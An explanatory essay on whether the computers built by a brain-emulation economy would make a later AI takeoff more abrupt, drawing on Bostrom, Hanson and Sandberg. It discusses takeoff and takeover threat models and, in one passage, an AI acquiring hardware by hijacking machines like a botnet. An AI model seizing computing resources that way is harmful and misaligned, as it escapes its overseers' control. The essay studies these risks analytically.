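# Compute overhang after an emulation economy and the speed of a later AI takeoff

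## What are an emulation economy, a second transition and a compute overhang?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular human brain into software, closely enough that the software thinks and behaves as that person would. Owners of these emulations could duplicate them like any other file. Each copy could do paid work but would need hardware to run on, so a society with this technology would have good reason to build computers on an enormous scale. Someone in that society might eventually build a machine intelligence from scratch. Few people have written about whether all those computers would make its rise to superhuman ability more sudden. The usual starting point is a few pages in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how machines might overtake human intelligence and what could go wrong.

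### Copying a brain

Bostrom divides brain emulation into three steps. First, technicians scan a brain. They might preserve it after death by vitrification, which turns the tissue into a kind of glass, then slice it thinly and image the slices with an array of electron microscopes. Second, software traces the nerve cells through the images, reconstructs their three-dimensional network, and attaches to each cell a mathematical model of how cells of that type behave. Third, a powerful enough computer runs the finished model, and each running copy, called an emulation, has a virtual world or a robot body so that it can perceive and act.

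The word "emulation" comes from computer science. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) use "simulation" for a model that reproduces outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The computing power required depends heavily on that level. Computers might one day be able to run a model of individual neurons and their connections, but they will never be able to run one of every elementary particle in the head.

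On their account, nobody has to understand intelligence to build an emulation. The builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which its state changes from one moment to the next, but they don't need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. So a society could be full of emulations and still not know how to design a mind.

None of this was close when Bostrom wrote. Nobody had emulated even *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped its wiring by the mid-1980s, but the map didn't show how strong each connection was or whether it excited or inhibited the next cell.

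### An economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson has done the most to work out what cheap emulations would do to the world. Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), a blog post from a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a commercial path to an emulation economy. A well-funded project gets one sane, cooperative emulation running at great expense, then looks for ways to cut the cost. Hanson expects several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily before further savings get hard. Sales begin once an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan. Owners then build as many as they can use and put the fast ones to work on things like better computer chips, and the economy settles into a faster rate of growth. The post calls these workers "bots", and their usual name, "ems", comes from the comments on the post.

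An emulation economy is one in which emulations do most of the work and computers are the main capital. Its workforce could grow faster than any human workforce, because people take about two decades to raise and train, whereas anyone with the file of a trained emulation can keep copying it until, as Bostrom notes, the copies fill the available hardware. Emulations could also run faster than a brain, though this takes more hardware, as running more copies does. In Bostrom's example, an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that rate is equivalent to about four and a half years of thinking.

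### The second transition

De novo AI is machine intelligence that people design or train, without copying it from a particular brain. Every AI system in use today is de novo AI. The phrase already appears in Yudkowsky's comments on Hanson's post. The boundary between de novo AI and emulation is a little fuzzy. Engineers could borrow principles from the brain without copying a particular one, which gives what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, and anyone who reorganises an emulation deeply enough is designing a new system.

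Bostrom calls the arrival of emulations the first transition and the later arrival of de novo AI the second. He expects a second transition to remain possible because AI is the stronger technology and would still have to be built. An emulation inherits the brain's layout, including a working memory that holds four or five items. It is good at seeing and talking because it has evolved circuits for them, but it must use general-purpose thought for programming or engineering. A designed mind could have specialized machinery for programming and engineering too. Mature AI would therefore make emulations obsolete, except as a way of preserving particular people, while no advance in emulation would make AI obsolete.

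Emulations would also be well placed to build their successors. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, asked Hanson to suppose that researchers could study for a century in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human, with working brains to experiment on. Would they really need more than a month to hand-code a superhuman AI? Hanson answered that the post had assumed a world without other forms of machine intelligence, which is fair but doesn't answer the question. The post does contain a hint of a longer wait. Hanson expected discoveries about reorganising minds to become very hard once the easy ones were gone, though perhaps not too hard for so rich a society. Given these two views, the gap between emulations and their successors could last anywhere from a month to a whole era, and the number of computers in place at the end would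 depend on its length.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. Bostrom puts the start at the point where a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country, and the end at a level vastly above the combined abilities of present-day humanity. Takeoff doesn't include the time machines take to reach the start, so someone can believe both that human-level AI is a century away and that takeoff would last two days.

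Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. People have no time to deliberate, and the outcome rests on precautions already in place.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years, enough to turn existing institutions to the problem but not to build new ones.
- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, with room for treaties, newly trained experts and second attempts.

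These categories are rough, and a takeoff lasting weeks fits none of them. They also refer to calendar time. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would live through more than 800 subjective years during a one-month takeoff.

For what sets the speed, Bostrom offers a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, at first from its makers and later perhaps from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain requires. Bostrom concedes that the equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms, but it does show why computers matter. Once the software works, its owners can get more out of it by running more copies or running it faster. Both require more computers but no new ideas, so recalcitrance is low when computers are plentiful.

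A more definite version appears in Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), which deals with a project whose emulated researchers work on making emulations cheaper. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years already spent, *h* the hardware the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can support. The number of researchers at work is then *h* times *e*, so

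ds/dt = h · e(s)

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, so that *e* = *cs* for some constant *c*, knowledge grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2/(*hc*) units of time. Ten times the hardware then cuts the doubling time to a tenth. This proportional case is an illustration added here to Shulman's equation. Shulman claims more broadly that, for a project already making steady progress, a tenfold increase in *h* could set off an explosion of improvement. Hanson replied that profits from emulations give a firm no special advantage in making them cheaper, since anyone else with money can invest in research too. He was objecting to the idea that one project would pull far ahead of the others, which doesn't affect the point that more hardware means more researchers.

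### Compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when more computing power than a new mind needs is already in place on the day its software first works. Suppose a program needs one computer. If only one suitable computer exists when programmers finish the program, the world gets one new mind, and the second has to wait until another computer is built. If a million exist, the same program could give the world a million new minds that day, or a smaller number that think faster.

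Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that when human-level software arrives, there may already be enough computing power to run "vast numbers of copies at great speed". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon call it a "computing overhang" in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). They describe the usual cause as processors getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write.

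The idea of a hardware overhang predates the term. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) suggests that hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people owned extremely fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking, so getting AI right could come as a sudden jolt. The phrase "hardware overhang" was in use by October 2010, when it appeared in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a conference talk given with Shulman and based on their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was using the phrase by May 2011. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Tallinn's warning that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed.

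Sandberg's post is still one of the clearest explanations of how an overhang arises. If hardware is what holds AI back, researchers will succeed about as soon as the largest machine they can afford is just good enough. They will have no spare computing power, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If they instead lack insight, hardware keeps improving after it is already sufficient, and the surplus grows every year until they succeed. Anyone who thinks the software is very hard should therefore expect AI to arrive late and then take off sharply. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth. The argument assumes that hardware keeps improving whether or not AI does, which was easier to assume in 2010, with Moore's law as the default, than it would be in a world where chipmakers build mainly for AI.

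The post acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to emulations. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, there will already be a compute overhang when the first emulations arrive. Sandberg still raised the idea of speeding up emulation to avoid a late and sudden AI, because people can bring emulation sooner by working harder on scanning. The post doesn't discuss how emulations would then affect the supply of computers. An emulation economy would accumulate chips because minds run on them, rather than for the largely unrelated reasons in the standard account.

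### Idle computers and busy ones

People use "overhang" for two different situations. In the first, computers are idle or doing work their owners would readily give up. In the second, computers are busy running a program so inefficient that a better one could do the same work on far fewer machines. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, describes the second situation, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines an overhang as hardware that people can divert to AI as soon as the software exists. This covers both situations, since people can divert busy machines as well as idle ones. AI Impacts also describes the reverse, in which the software comes before cheap hardware and the first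 powerful AIs are expensive and remain rare.

Suppose each of the million computers in the earlier example now runs one emulation, and every emulation has a job. A programmer then finishes an AI that can do an emulation's work on a hundredth of a computer. No machine is idle, so anyone counting spare computers would report no overhang. Yet the same machines could run a hundred million of the new AIs instead of a million emulations. The programmer needs to rent only one computer to run the first hundred, but running all hundred million would require every owner to switch off an emulation that is doing paid work.

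An emulation economy would mostly be in this second condition. Bostrom argues that in a competitive market investors would bid up the price of computing until one more emulation cost about as much to run as it earned. At such prices few owners would leave a machine idle. This seems to imply, though Bostrom does not say so, that a new AI would find little free hardware and that the overhang would consist mainly of the emulations' inefficiency. Some hardware would still be idle, as in any market. But the AI could get most machines only as fast as their owners sold or rented them, or as fast as it could hijack them, as people do to build botnets.

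An emulation economy would have far more hardware than a world without emulations, which suggests a more abrupt AI takeoff when de novo AI arrives. But it would also have many fast digital minds, much closer to the new AI in speed than biological humans are, which suggests a less abrupt takeoff. Bostrom leaned toward the less abrupt takeoff.

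## What did Bostrom say about AI arriving after emulations?

Bostrom discusses AI arriving after emulations on pages 242 to 245 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether anyone should promote research on brain emulation. The reason to want emulations is the control problem, the difficulty of getting a superintelligent machine to do what its makers would want. The harder this looks for AI built from scratch, the more tempting it is to copy human minds instead. Bostrom judges the choice by existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future, and he gives people alive today no more weight than people who might live later.

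### Aiming at emulations and getting something else

One worry is that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Long before anyone could run a whole brain, the research would yield data about the brain's wiring and better models of parts of the cortex, which engineers could use to build neuromorphic AI. Bostrom expects this kind of AI to be less safe, on average, than AI designed from scratch, because engineers can copy pieces of the brain without understanding how the whole works. Emulation also relies on copying, but an emulation would probably have human-like motives, which neuromorphic AI would not have by default. People who pursued emulation because they thought it safest could therefore end up with the most dangerous of the three technologies.

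In the book, Bostrom thinks this detour has a good chance of happening. Bostrom (2014) is more definite in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a short article from that September. He writes that emulation research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. If that's right, we are unlikely to end up in a world full of emulations but without de novo AI. The rest of the argument starts from that world anyway.

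### Would the arrival of emulations be safer than the arrival of AI?

Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulations on pages 242 and 243, and he has doubts about all of them.

People already know what human minds are good and bad at, so an emulation's abilities should be easier to understand than an AI's. But people can't predict how an emulation will respond when programmers try to make it smarter just from knowing what it can do today. Careful designers might be able to build an AI whose development is easier to predict.

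Emulations might also inherit human motives, but this could require very accurate copying, and human motives are not always reassuring. It is hard to know how even an exceptionally decent person would behave if they became far more intelligent, lived in a very strange environment, and had a chance to take over the world.

The remaining advantage is a slower takeoff. Bostrom says it isn't clear why emulations should bring one, but he tentatively offers two reasons. There might be less compute overhang, because emulations use computers less efficiently than AI can. Or an AI might be able to absorb all the available computing power into one giant mind, whereas emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers.

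To illustrate the point about efficiency with invented numbers, suppose the world has 10,000 suitable computers, an emulation needs 100 of them, and an equally able AI needs one. If AI comes first, its owners can run 10,000 copies immediately, but if emulations come first, only 100 can run until more computers are available.

Even if the takeoff were slower, Bostrom is unsure that this would be good overall. It could make the control problem easier, but it would also make it more likely that several competing powers came out of the transition with none in charge, and he very much doubts that this outcome is desirable.

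Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, goes further than Bostrom in doubting the slower takeoff. Grace thinks an emulation transition might even be faster than an AI transition, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. The note gives this idea only one sentence, but Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speeds contains an argument that would support it. He writes on page 68 that making the first emulation is mostly a problem of scanning brains and interpreting the images, while improving it afterwards is mostly a software problem, which could be much easier. If scanning or interpretation is the last problem to be solved, and computing power is plentiful by then, the developers may have done little to make the emulation efficient, so there could be easy efficiency gains left. They could also try simple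 experiments, like adding neurons to some area of the cortex, or scan more people with different talents. Progress could therefore be quick at first, though Bostrom expects it to get harder again once these options run out.

The claim that emulations would arrive gently is weak, and Bostrom treats it that way. His comments on the AI that comes later matter more here.

### Two waves of risk

A world with emulations would still have reasons to build AI. Besides the limits of the brain's layout, Bostrom lists several disadvantages of emulations in an endnote on page 301. Human minds share knowledge slowly, through language, but designers could let copies of the same AI transfer skills and information directly. Designers could also leave out the parts of the brain that helped our ancestors deal with the natural environment and are of little use to software. They could use fast step-by-step processing,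 which brains lack, and add modules for tasks like planning or searching data. A company might also find AI easier to patent than a copy of a person, and less morally awkward to use.

If AI comes first, humanity may face only one dangerous transition, because mature AI would leave little demand for emulations. If emulations come first, humanity faces the combined risk of their arrival and the later arrival of AI.

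Two dangerous transitions could still be better than one if the first made the second much safer. Bostrom gives two reasons to think the emulation transition would make the AI transition safer (pp. 243–244).

The first is that emulations would narrow the gap in ability between the AI and whoever is trying to control it. They would think at digital speeds and might far outnumber biological humans. Bostrom therefore expects the AI transition to be "less explosive" than it would be without emulations. But he calls this consideration "not too weighty", because even a very large number of fast human-level thinkers might not be able to keep up with something that thinks better than any of them.

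Bostrom gives the argument more weight if the emulations are also smarter than ordinary people, or are at least copies of the most able people. That would have the same advantages as raising human intelligence by biological means, which he discusses a few pages earlier. On his account, work on the control problem depends heavily on foresight and theoretical insight, while building AI involves a lot of trial and error, so extra intelligence should help control research more than AI development. Smarter people are also more likely to see that there is a control problem.

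Extra speed wouldn't obviously help in the same way. Bostrom observes on page 233 that accelerating everything would only change the dates. He doesn't apply this to emulations, but it seems to follow that emulations who were merely fast could bring the dangerous AI closer about as quickly as they brought the solution closer. They would still gain an advantage over things that don't speed up, such as biological humans.

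The other reason is that emulations could make better use of a project's lead over its competitors. A project that was only months ahead could give a team of fast, cooperative emulations a very long subjective time to work on safe AI before anyone else had emulations. This depends on the leading project being careful and having a lead of some size. Bostrom admits in an endnote that it might not have one. He also notes that the argument would not apply if one power had already gained control of the world without emulations, since that power could take its time anyway.

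### The verdict, and an easy misreading

Bostrom concludes on page 244 that if emulations come first, "it looks like the risk of the AI transition would be reduced". But he finds it "very unclear" how the combined risk of the emulation transition and the later AI transition compares with the risk of building AI first. He thinks the emulation-first path should seem attractive only to someone who is quite pessimistic about biological humans managing an AI transition, even after allowing for how people and institutions might have improved by then.

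Bostrom thought emulations would probably make the later transition to AI safer. His reservation was that humanity would first have to get through another dangerous transition, the one to emulations.

Bostrom comes closest to the misreading on page 252, where he discusses why rival developers should collaborate. He warns that a transition to emulations would create a new technology race, which would reduce the chance of solving the control problem before AI arrived. Such a race could make the AI transition worse. It is also in tension with his argument about the frontrunner's lead, which works best when nobody is close behind, and he doesn't weigh the two against each other. Still, the remark is about competition between emulation powers, and the judgement he gives "on balance" is the one on page 244.

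The two transitions are easy to confuse, and Grace's summary mixes them up. Most of it follows the book closely, including the point that a second transition should be less explosive because emulations are already numerous and fast. But Grace concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, and that its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second is included. In the book, emulation makes the transition to AI safer, and that transition comes second in this sequence.

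Bostrom doesn't turn his verdict into a flat recommendation for or against emulation research. He says on page 245 that promoting it makes most sense for someone who meets four conditions:

- They are very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem for AI.
- They are not too worried about neuromorphic AI, about a world of several competing powers, or about the second transition.
- They think emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.
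- They want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

A compute overhang could make a difference to the condition about the second transition. Anyone who thinks an emulation economy's computers would make the AI transition much more violent has a reason to worry about that transition that Bostrom doesn't discuss in these pages.

### Where the overhang goes missing

The omission is a little surprising, because Bostrom has just explained why overhangs matter. On pages 240 and 241, immediately before turning to emulation, he argues that fast progress in computer hardware is probably bad. One of his reasons is that programmers need time to find out what they can do with computers of a given power. When hardware improves quickly, they spend less time with each generation, so they are less likely to find a successful design for AI on the weakest computers that could run it.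 By the time they do find one, computers are probably well past that minimum, so there is an overhang and the takeoff is faster.

Bostrom thinks the faster takeoff would probably add to the danger, mainly because there would be less time to react and it would be harder to contain an AI by limiting its hardware. He allows for some benefits, and his conclusion about hardware is tentative.

An emulation economy looks like an extreme case of this, because demand for computers would be enormous and fast workers could design better ones. If rapid hardware progress generally makes the arrival of AI more explosive, an emulation economy should too. Yet when Bostrom discusses the AI transition two pages later, he mentions only factors that would make it less explosive.

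Bostrom's other remarks about overhang in this part of the book are about the arrival of emulations. He suggests that their inefficiency would leave less hardware to spare. In an endnote on page 301, he adds that speeding up emulation research might just make emulations arrive earlier, with less overhang and less time to prepare. In another note on the same page, he recommends supporting brain scanning over modelling neurons, partly because the bottleneck for emulation would then be less likely to be scanning and more likely to be computing hardware. A hardware bottleneck would tend to slow the takeoff.

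None of this applies to the AI transition, where the inefficiency of emulations seems to have the opposite effect. In the example above, 10,000 computers could run only 100 emulations. Suppose the emulation economy then grows until it has ten million computers and 100,000 emulations. When somebody writes the AI that needs only one computer, there are enough machines to run ten million copies. The inefficiency that made the first transition gentler has given people a reason to build the hardware that makes the second more abrupt. This step of the argument is not in Bostrom's chapter.

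### What Bostrom says in an endnote

Bostrom does consider the possibility in chapter 11 of the book, where he asks how one power might come to dominate a world that had several competing powers after the first transition (p. 177). One way is for emulated researchers to develop self-improving AI, giving the power that gets it first a decisive advantage. In an endnote to this passage (p. 289), he writes that hardware overhang is a reason to expect the first machine intelligence revolution to be swift, but that it "does not apply here". He adds that there could be other sources of rapid gain, such as a dramatic software breakthrough in going from emulations to purely synthetic minds.

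So he didn't overlook the overhang. He dismissed it in a sentence, without giving a reason.

The most natural reason is that, in a competitive emulation economy, the emulations would already be using nearly all the computers. If an overhang has to consist of idle hardware, Bostrom is right, or nearly right.

But Bostrom's exception for a software breakthrough still allows for much of the overhang. If the breakthrough is a mind that needs far less computing than an emulation, the gain from it depends on how many computers people can move from emulations to AI. Bostrom counts this as a gain from software, while AI Impacts, with its broader definition, could count it as overhang. The disagreement is partly about the word "overhang", and the choice of definition doesn't change how many computers people can move to AI.

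Bostrom may also mean "explosive" in a relative sense. On page 177 he measures the steepness of the second transition against the general speed of events at the time, so the faster things are already happening, the less steep it tends to be. In chapter 14 he likewise argues from how close the emulations would be to the AI, not from how many days the transition would take. An AI takeoff could therefore be very fast for biological humans and still be less steep, in this sense, than one in a world without emulations. On that reading, a large overhang wouldn't automatically refute him. It would have to be large enough, and easy enough for the AI to use, that the AI outpaced the emulations as well.

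## How much computing would an emulation economy build?

The amount of hardware emulations would leave for a later AI depends on how much each emulation needs and how many emulations people could afford to run.

### One emulation

Nobody knows how much computing an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail it has to include. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom made a rough estimate for each level of detail. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the number of arithmetic operations each part needs per step and by the number of steps per second, which gives a total in operations per second (FLOP/s).

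| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical behaviour of small pieces of neurons | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Chemicals in each piece | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Proteins in each piece | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| States and positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

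Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still calls the requirements "radically uncertain". It calculates them for two fairly simple models as reference points. In the simpler one, a neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In the more detailed one, a neuron has five connected compartments, with equations for the electric currents through its membrane. Its synapses (the junctions between neurons) also briefly get stronger or weaker with use.

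Even the detailed model may leave out too much. It doesn't include lasting changes in synapses, so the emulation couldn't form new memories. It also omits the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust how whole regions behave. A realistic neuron might also need hundreds of compartments.

According to the data published with the report, running the detailed model of a human brain in real time takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the program updates all of them 10,000 times a second. A synapse costs about 8 operations per update, so the synapses need

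1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The neurons add only about 3 × 10¹⁷, or 2% of the total. The 2008 estimate for roughly this level of detail was 700 times higher because Sandberg and Bostrom chose a model with more than 2,000 times as many compartments, not because programmers have since made emulation that much more efficient.

Most of this arithmetic is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second, so nearly all of the 10,000 updates each second happen when no signal has reached the synapse. Between signals, the quantities that describe a synapse just decay along known curves, so the program can wait until a signal arrives and then calculate all the decay at once. This takes about 100 operations, compared with 8 for a regular update. If a signal arrives once a second, the program does 100 operations per synapse in that second instead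 of 80,000, which is 800 times fewer.

The computing needed for the whole emulation falls by a factor of only about 44, because the program still has to update each neuron's continuously changing electrical state at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues put the overall saving at several orders of magnitude, which seems too high for this model. Even if the synapses needed no computing, the neurons would still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning adds to the requirement, as does the time chips lose fetching scattered data and passing signals to one another, so a plausible range is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

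An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations of this kind per second. Its advertised speed is several times higher, but that figure is for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and a brain simulation mostly does other operations. Counting only arithmetic, one emulation would need 2,300 to 7,700 H100s.

Memory raises the hardware requirement. An inactive synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store its state. At about 20 bytes per synapse, including some extra variables for learning, the brain takes up roughly 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain would take more than 40,000 of them. If the emulation could do without its weakest synapses, it might need only a single petabyte, which would fit on about 12,000 chips.

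One emulation needs computing hardware equivalent to between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s. At a middle figure of 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run.

Experience so far suggests this could be optimistic. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even the simplest kind of human-scale simulation would need 20,000 chips, which would spend most of their time moving data. The closest attempt so far, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real speed. It had about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain, and its makers had to guess much of the wiring from an MRI scan.

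Memory has also improved much more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024 and find that the newer one had 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. If memory remains the limit on running emulations, they will get cheaper more slowly than the usual figures for computer progress suggest.

### A billion emulations

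*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, implies that the world's AI chips will have the combined computing power of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If that is right, they could run about 2,000 emulations in total.

A billion emulations would need 2 × 10¹³ H100-equivalents, which is half a million times as many. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 2 × 10¹³ of them would use 1.4 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is about 700 times humanity's present energy use from all sources, and roughly a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

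An emulation economy on today's chips is therefore impossible. It would need far better chips, far leaner emulations, or both.

Emulation hardware could in principle become far more efficient. At 14 megawatts, an emulation on H100s would use about 700,000 times as much power as the brain it copies. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumes that an emulation needs only 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, which is a few hundred times less processing and about 30 times less memory than the estimate above. Hanson concludes that if computers were made of molecule-sized mechanical parts, which nobody has yet done, billions of emulations could live and work in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling.

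The computing power available to a later AI depends heavily on whether emulations get cheaper because chips do or because each emulation needs less computing power. Suppose the cost of an emulation has to fall 1,000-fold, from $40,000 an hour to $40, before ordinary employers will hire it. If the whole improvement comes from cheaper chips, the money that once bought 40 million H100-equivalents will buy 40 billion, enough to run two million emulations. If it all comes from emulations needing less computing power, the original 40 million will run the same number. Both economies have two million emulations and have spent the same amount on hardware, but the first has 1,000 times as much computing power for an AI to use.

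This comparison, which neither Hanson nor Bostrom makes, suggests that the number of emulations is a poor guide to the size of a later overhang unless we also know how much computing each one uses. Emulations that used less computing wouldn't necessarily keep the hardware stock small for long. Once they were cheap enough to earn a profit, their owners would want to buy more computers.

### Why the population and the computers grow together

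Hanson's argument for this begins with an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to make a copy of her. The copy would have to earn its own living, but it could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. If lawyers earn more than a copy needs to live and repay the loan, she may well think the copy's life would be worth living and agree.

Now there are two lawyers, and the same offer is still worth accepting. Copying continues until wages in the trade fall to about the lowest amount any suitable emulation will work for. This would happen even if most emulations refused to be copied, because a few willing ones can supply the whole market.

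In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that wage has to cover the rent on the hardware, a share of the cost of training the original, and whatever it takes to get a second good emulation to compete for the job. Spread over a million copies, the training cost per worker is close to zero, so hardware rent is the main part of the wage.

This is Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth drives wages down to subsistence, with computer rent in place of food. A post on Econlib, an economics site, calls the theory "a colossal failure for centuries" when applied to biological humans, but says it would hold for minds that people can copy like software. Human populations have not grown fast enough to use up the gains from economic growth, but emulation populations could. Hanson notes that their numbers can grow as fast as factories can produce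 new brains and bodies, if somebody pays for them.

The argument depends on those factories. If wages are higher than the rent on hardware, the gap can close in two ways. When manufacturers can easily make more computers, the number of emulations rises and wages fall towards the rent. When they can't, employers bid against one another for the existing computers, and the rent rises towards the wage. Bostrom's point about investors bidding up the price of computing describes the second case. Wages end up close to rents either way, but computers become abundant only in the first case. So evidence that emulations were earning bare subsistence wouldn't by itself show that hardware was abundant.

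Emulations or governments might also limit the population. Hanson suggests that a family of copies could agree to limit its numbers to keep the price of its labor up, much as a software company charges more than the cost of making another copy. Governments could set minimum wages, but Hanson thinks that places with such laws would lose business to places without them, and that the further the minimum was above the market wage, the harder employers would try to evade it by using hidden copies. This seems right if many countries compete, but much less certain if one government controls most of the chip factories.

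Where emulations are cheap, they should also take up most of the hardware. Hanson expects employers with low-wage emulations to spend less on the other computers and tools that make each worker more productive. Employers would also try to avoid paying for hardware to run idle minds. An emulation that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen needs hardware all day, while a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much per hour of work. Hanson therefore expects most workers to be short-lived copies.

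Faster emulations need more processors, but not much more memory. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) gives the example of Anna, who runs twice as fast as Ben but needs about the same amount of memory to store her brain. So an economy of fast emulations would have more processing power per byte of memory than an economy of slow ones, even if both had the same population.

### How fast the stock could grow

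Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts some of this into a standard model of economic growth. Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. At first, all the labour is human. Once machines can do human jobs and are cheap enough, investors can add to *L* by buying computers. The machines could be emulations or AI, since the model doesn't depend on how their software works.

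In steady growth, the growth rate of output before machine workers arrive is

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* that of the human population, and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years. Output then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, which is roughly normal for the modern world.

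When machines do the work, human labour drops out of the formula and its weight of 0.25 moves to computers. Falling computer prices now have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02, because they make workers cheaper as well as tools. The denominator also falls, from 0.48 to 0.23, because a slowly growing supply of people no longer limits the return on everything else. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

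The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If output responds 20% more strongly to each input, the economy doubles in less than six months. If customers still want some services from real humans, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months. In another version, Hanson lets technology improve with experience, and growth can then keep accelerating without settling at a steady rate.

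The model also implies a growth rate for the hardware, though Hanson doesn't calculate it. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, about 35% a year, continuously compounded like the other rates here. Total pay grows in proportion to output, at 45% a year, so the number of workers has to grow by the sum of these rates, about 80% a year. Nearly all these workers run on computers, so if each keeps needing the same amount of computing, the hardware stock doubles about every ten months. Starting from 40 million H100-equivalents, it would take 16 to 17 years to reach the 2 × 10¹³ needed for a billion emulations.

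By then computers would be about 300 times cheaper. If their energy use per operation had fallen by the same factor, the billion emulations would need a little over twice humanity's present energy use. Supplying that much energy would be a huge undertaking, but not an absurd one for an economy that had grown more than a thousandfold.

Some of the model's assumptions raise its estimates. New machines start work as soon as they are bought, nothing wears out, and energy imposes no separate limit. The price of computers keeps halving on schedule, even though physical limits may eventually stop it. But Hanson calls the estimates conservative because the model assumes that emulations don't speed up technical progress, which seems unlikely in a world full of tireless engineers.

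Hanson later forecast much faster growth. In the io9 interview, Hanson says the emulation economy might double every month, because factories can turn out electronic workers quickly. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about such a society, has it doubling every few weeks. A chip factory takes years to build today, so growth this fast would require emulations to transform construction, mining and energy supply as well as office work. Monthly doubling is best treated as an upper estimate. But even in the slower model, hardware grows about a thousandfold in nine years.

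### Which breakthrough comes last

The amount of spare hardware when emulations first arrive depends on what has been holding them back. Sandberg's 2010 post implies there will be none if developers have been waiting for enough computing power, and perhaps a great deal if they have been waiting for better scans or neuroscience. Hanson's 1994 essay predicts a sharp transition partly because it assumes the computers will be ready first.

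Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would exist at the start. They think a lot depends on whether owners can keep control of their computers, because emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

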